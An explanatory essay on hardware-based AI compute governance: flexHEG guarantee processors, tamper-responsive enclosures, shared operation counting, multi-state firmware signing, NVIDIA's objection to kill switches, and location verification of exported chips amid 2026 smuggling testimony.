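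The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which David Dalrymple conceived. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argued that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure nobody can break them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to promises between rival states, such as a promise not to train models above a certain size. Neither state would want the other's inspectors reading its code, and they would struggle to find a third party that both trusted. A device that checks compliance on site and reports only the result could replace the inspectors.

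### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

The first component is a "guarantee processor", a small computer between the AI chip and the outside world. Instructions and data pass through it, so it can inspect them, encrypt what leaves and block anything that breaks a rule. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes making its design open source, so that outsiders can compare randomly selected chips with the published plans. The processor can also check the AI chip's reports about its own work by recomputing a random sample of the results.

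An enclosure stops the owner from cutting the guarantee processor out. A tamper-evident one is enough if inspectors visit and the agreement only requires that violations be detected. But an owner who no longer cares about getting caught would open it. To enforce a limit on future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the owner can bypass the processor.

In one possible design, a mesh of fine wires surrounds the device and a sensor measures the mesh's electrical resistance. A drill would break a wire and change the reading, and capacitors would then send a destructive voltage into the chip. A battery keeps the sensors working if the power is cut. Cooling complicates the design because a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to release while still keeping probes out.

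### From counting operations to refusing them

Suppose several states agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). If 10,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach the cap in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Each chip does only a ten-thousandth of the work, so the guarantee processors have to keep a shared count. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to do this:

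1. The owner switches every chip off and on again to clear any stored data. Each guarantee processor starts a new count at zero.
2. The processor counts the operations its own chip performs, for example from the chip's internal counters or its power use.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a list of every chip that contributed to the data and how many operations each had performed.
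4. The receiving processor merges this list with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip.
5. If the next operation would take the total above the cap, the processor blocks it.

Here is the same procedure with two chips and a cap of 10,000:

```
A does 2,000, sends result to B      B's list: A 2,000
B does 1,000, sends result to A      A's list: A 2,000   B 1,000   total 3,000
A does 6,900 more                    A's list: A 8,900   B 1,000   total 9,900
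A tries to do 200 more               total would be 10,100, so A's processor refuses
```

The list prevents double counting. With only a running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 after the second line and got 5,000. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

A developer could try to evade the cap by stopping just below it, saving the half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary training data. The guarantee processor therefore has to check large amounts of outside data before accepting them. It could require that an auditor has inspected the data and published its hash, or that the hash appeared on a public blockchain at least three months earlier. With that delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs and more than two years of waiting in total.

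Other evasions are harder to stop. A developer could train several smaller networks, each below the cap, and send each question to whichever network handles it best. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large network, so a lower cap could partly offset this evasion. They also acknowledge that a chip cannot detect intent. It cannot distinguish a user who searches for weaknesses in a computer system to repair them from one who means to exploit them.

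### Who may sign an update?

The rules must be changeable, because training methods improve and the guarantee processor's firmware (its built-in software) will have bugs. Petrie and Aarne propose that a k-of-n quorum (any k of n authorised signers) sign each update, instead of the manufacturer alone. Their short sample program counts valid signatures from a list of authorised signers and ignores duplicates. Adjusting the cap within a set range might need a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might need a larger one.

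The sample program does not check version numbers, so by itself it would accept an old, looser set of rules that once had enough signatures. The approvals that Drift's attacker had collected stayed valid in a similar way. Chips with rollback protection avoid this problem by rejecting any version with a number lower than the one stored in secure memory.

An owner who dislikes a new rule could also refuse to install the update that contains it. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that firmware expire, perhaps every three months. A chip without a fresh update would stop working or fall back to a basic set of permitted uses. They note that expiry is the only reliable way to shut off a chip remotely, because an owner can block any message that tells it to stop. Expiry also gives the people who sign updates far more power than if old firmware ran forever.

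If the chip maker alone holds the key, no other keyholder can cause a deadlock. But the company's management could loosen the rule for a favoured customer, and its government could order it to tighten the rule for a rival and could try to keep the order secret, as Britain did with Apple. The theft of a key could go unnoticed for a long time, because a data centre's owner who is offered a validly signed update without the cap would benefit from installing it and keeping quiet. Outsiders would find out only if chips had to attest which firmware they were running and somebody noticed an unpublished version.

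If one government holds the key, it can stop data centres in other countries by declining to renew their firmware. The owners would easily recognise coercion, because it would come as a demand attached to the next renewal. A budget dispute or computer failure at the responsible agency would also stop the chips, and at first outsiders could not tell whether the agency had meant to stop them. Foreign buyers would have good reason to look for other chips, and a rival state would not accept these as proof of anything.

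Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the design's most distinctive advantages in international governance, where a group of states could share control. For example, seven states could hold one key each, with five signatures required to approve an update. A state whose key had been stolen might find out by seeing its signature on an update it had never approved.

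Any three of the seven states can block an update. If firmware never expires, a deadlock leaves the old rules in force, along with any bugs. If it expires every three months, the same three states can shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign updates. Everyone would anticipate this as the deadline approached, and the states that depended least on AI would have the strongest bargaining position. A basic set of uses that are always permitted, such as running small groups of chips, would reduce the harm from a shutdown. However, nobody could reliably force owners to update that basic set, so a loophole in it might last as long as the chips.

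Coercion within the group would be harder to recognise. A powerful state might pressure four others into signing, and the chips would accept the five signatures because they are valid. If the group published every update, outsiders could at least see who had signed. The five could also use their first update to remove the other two as signers, since an update can change how the chips approve later ones. A timelock would delay the update, giving the two states time to object or to keep their chips from installing it. The sample program has no timelock, although the design allows further conditions on updates.

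Dalrymple originally wanted the rules to limit future rules, so that no update could, for example, force chips to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues judged this infeasible for early versions, because someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to check, then write a permanent layer of firmware without serious mistakes. They concluded that the best way to serve the same purpose was to avoid forced updates. The chips would verify claims about their use, and owners might also commit them to a rule for a fixed period that nobody could shorten.

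This version is closer to self-binding, because the owner chooses the rule and no outsider gets an off-switch. It also binds for less time, since a state can let its commitment lapse. Others would get some warning if every state had promised to renew well before the expiry date. Even under the stricter version, states that can make AI chips could gradually leave the arrangement by making chips without built-in rules.

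### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, publicly opposes building off-switches into them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company's August 2025 statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". NVIDIA argued that such features would give hackers a way into the chip and create other vulnerabilities, and that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor.

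The flexHEG papers had answered part of this a few months earlier. Their design is open to inspection, so its controls would not be secret. The circuit that destroys a chip after tampering is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely. If several states must approve each rule, none can easily use the chips for its own political ends. Petrie and colleagues still concede that such a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse".

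These answers deal with secrecy better than with fragility. An ordinary chip keeps working when its maker's update system breaks down. A chip with expiring firmware does not, so an attacker who disrupted the signing process for three months could stop every data centre that relied on it. NVIDIA's objection is therefore strong against expiring firmware and licences. It is much weaker against chips that only verify claims, because stealing the update keys would then let an attacker falsify reports but would not provide a ready-made way to turn the chips off. (A guarantee processor on the main data path could still fail and take the chip with it.)

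### What people have built, and what has broken

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) still described flexHEGs as conceptual. A few pieces existed as prototypes. One measured an AI chip's power use in fine detail. Another used existing protected processors to test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. The shared count of operations, the quorum for updates and the enclosure for a hot AI chip had been designed but not built.

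The evidence on physical protection therefore comes from other devices. Sealed enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. As of April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices. No publicly known attack had broken any of them, although one had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they found the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost matters because a large training run needs thousands of chips. An attack that cost $100,000 per chip would add $1 billion to the cost of cheating with 10,000 of them.

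Today's AI chips have weaker protection. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA did not claim that its confidential computing feature could withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and the cheap circuit boards of 2025 later provided a way to undermine its attestation. Attackers can also target a device's check of its firmware's signature at startup. Without the right defences, a well-timed voltage disturbance can make the check pass when it should fail. The owner could then run unapproved firmware, no matter how many states were supposed to sign it.

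The proponents hoped to have flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimated that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace ordinary chips in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work on them. By that estimate, even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, this would not happen before the end of 2028. Replacing the network card that connects a server's chips to other servers would be quicker, but an owner could detach the new card more easily than a processor inside the chip.

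### Checking where exported chips are

Location checks need much less new hardware, and smuggling has given governments an immediate reason to want them. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

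Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) cites internal documents showing $13.3 billion in contracts for NVIDIA equipment in 2024 and 2025. The documents do not prove that any of the equipment reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, but The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) adds that some attempts to inspect shipments had been refused. A reliable location check would give investigators evidence even if a customer refused an inspection.

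The usual way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to return a signed reply to a trusted server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look more distant but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. The weak point is that someone who extracted the chip's signing key could have a computer near the server answer for a chip in another country.

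NVIDIA already has a tool of this kind, free software called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, three days before the hearing, it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use the software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software estimates chips' locations from server data and communication delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The results can support audits by the US agency that enforces export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate from the research centre CSET that such checks are accurate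 to about 20 miles at best, enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai but not to identify a particular warehouse.

Fleet Intelligence constrains NVIDIA's customers, but it leaves the checking to NVIDIA, which earns money from every chip it sells them. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that a new compliance chief will report to Huang and the board. That gives the board its own source of information, but a regulator would still need direct access to the measurements.

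The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips. Only the signals would create a technical check that did not rely on inspectors or company statements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

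Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement chip tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). In November, the bill was one of three chip security bills that the Senate might add to its annual defence bill. Congress was still considering further export controls when Huang testified.

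A location check cannot identify who is using a chip. In his opening statement at the hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers working remotely on American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could pass every location check because they are in the places listed in their paperwork. A guarantee processor would monitor more of the work itself, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it could not determine who ultimately benefits from it.
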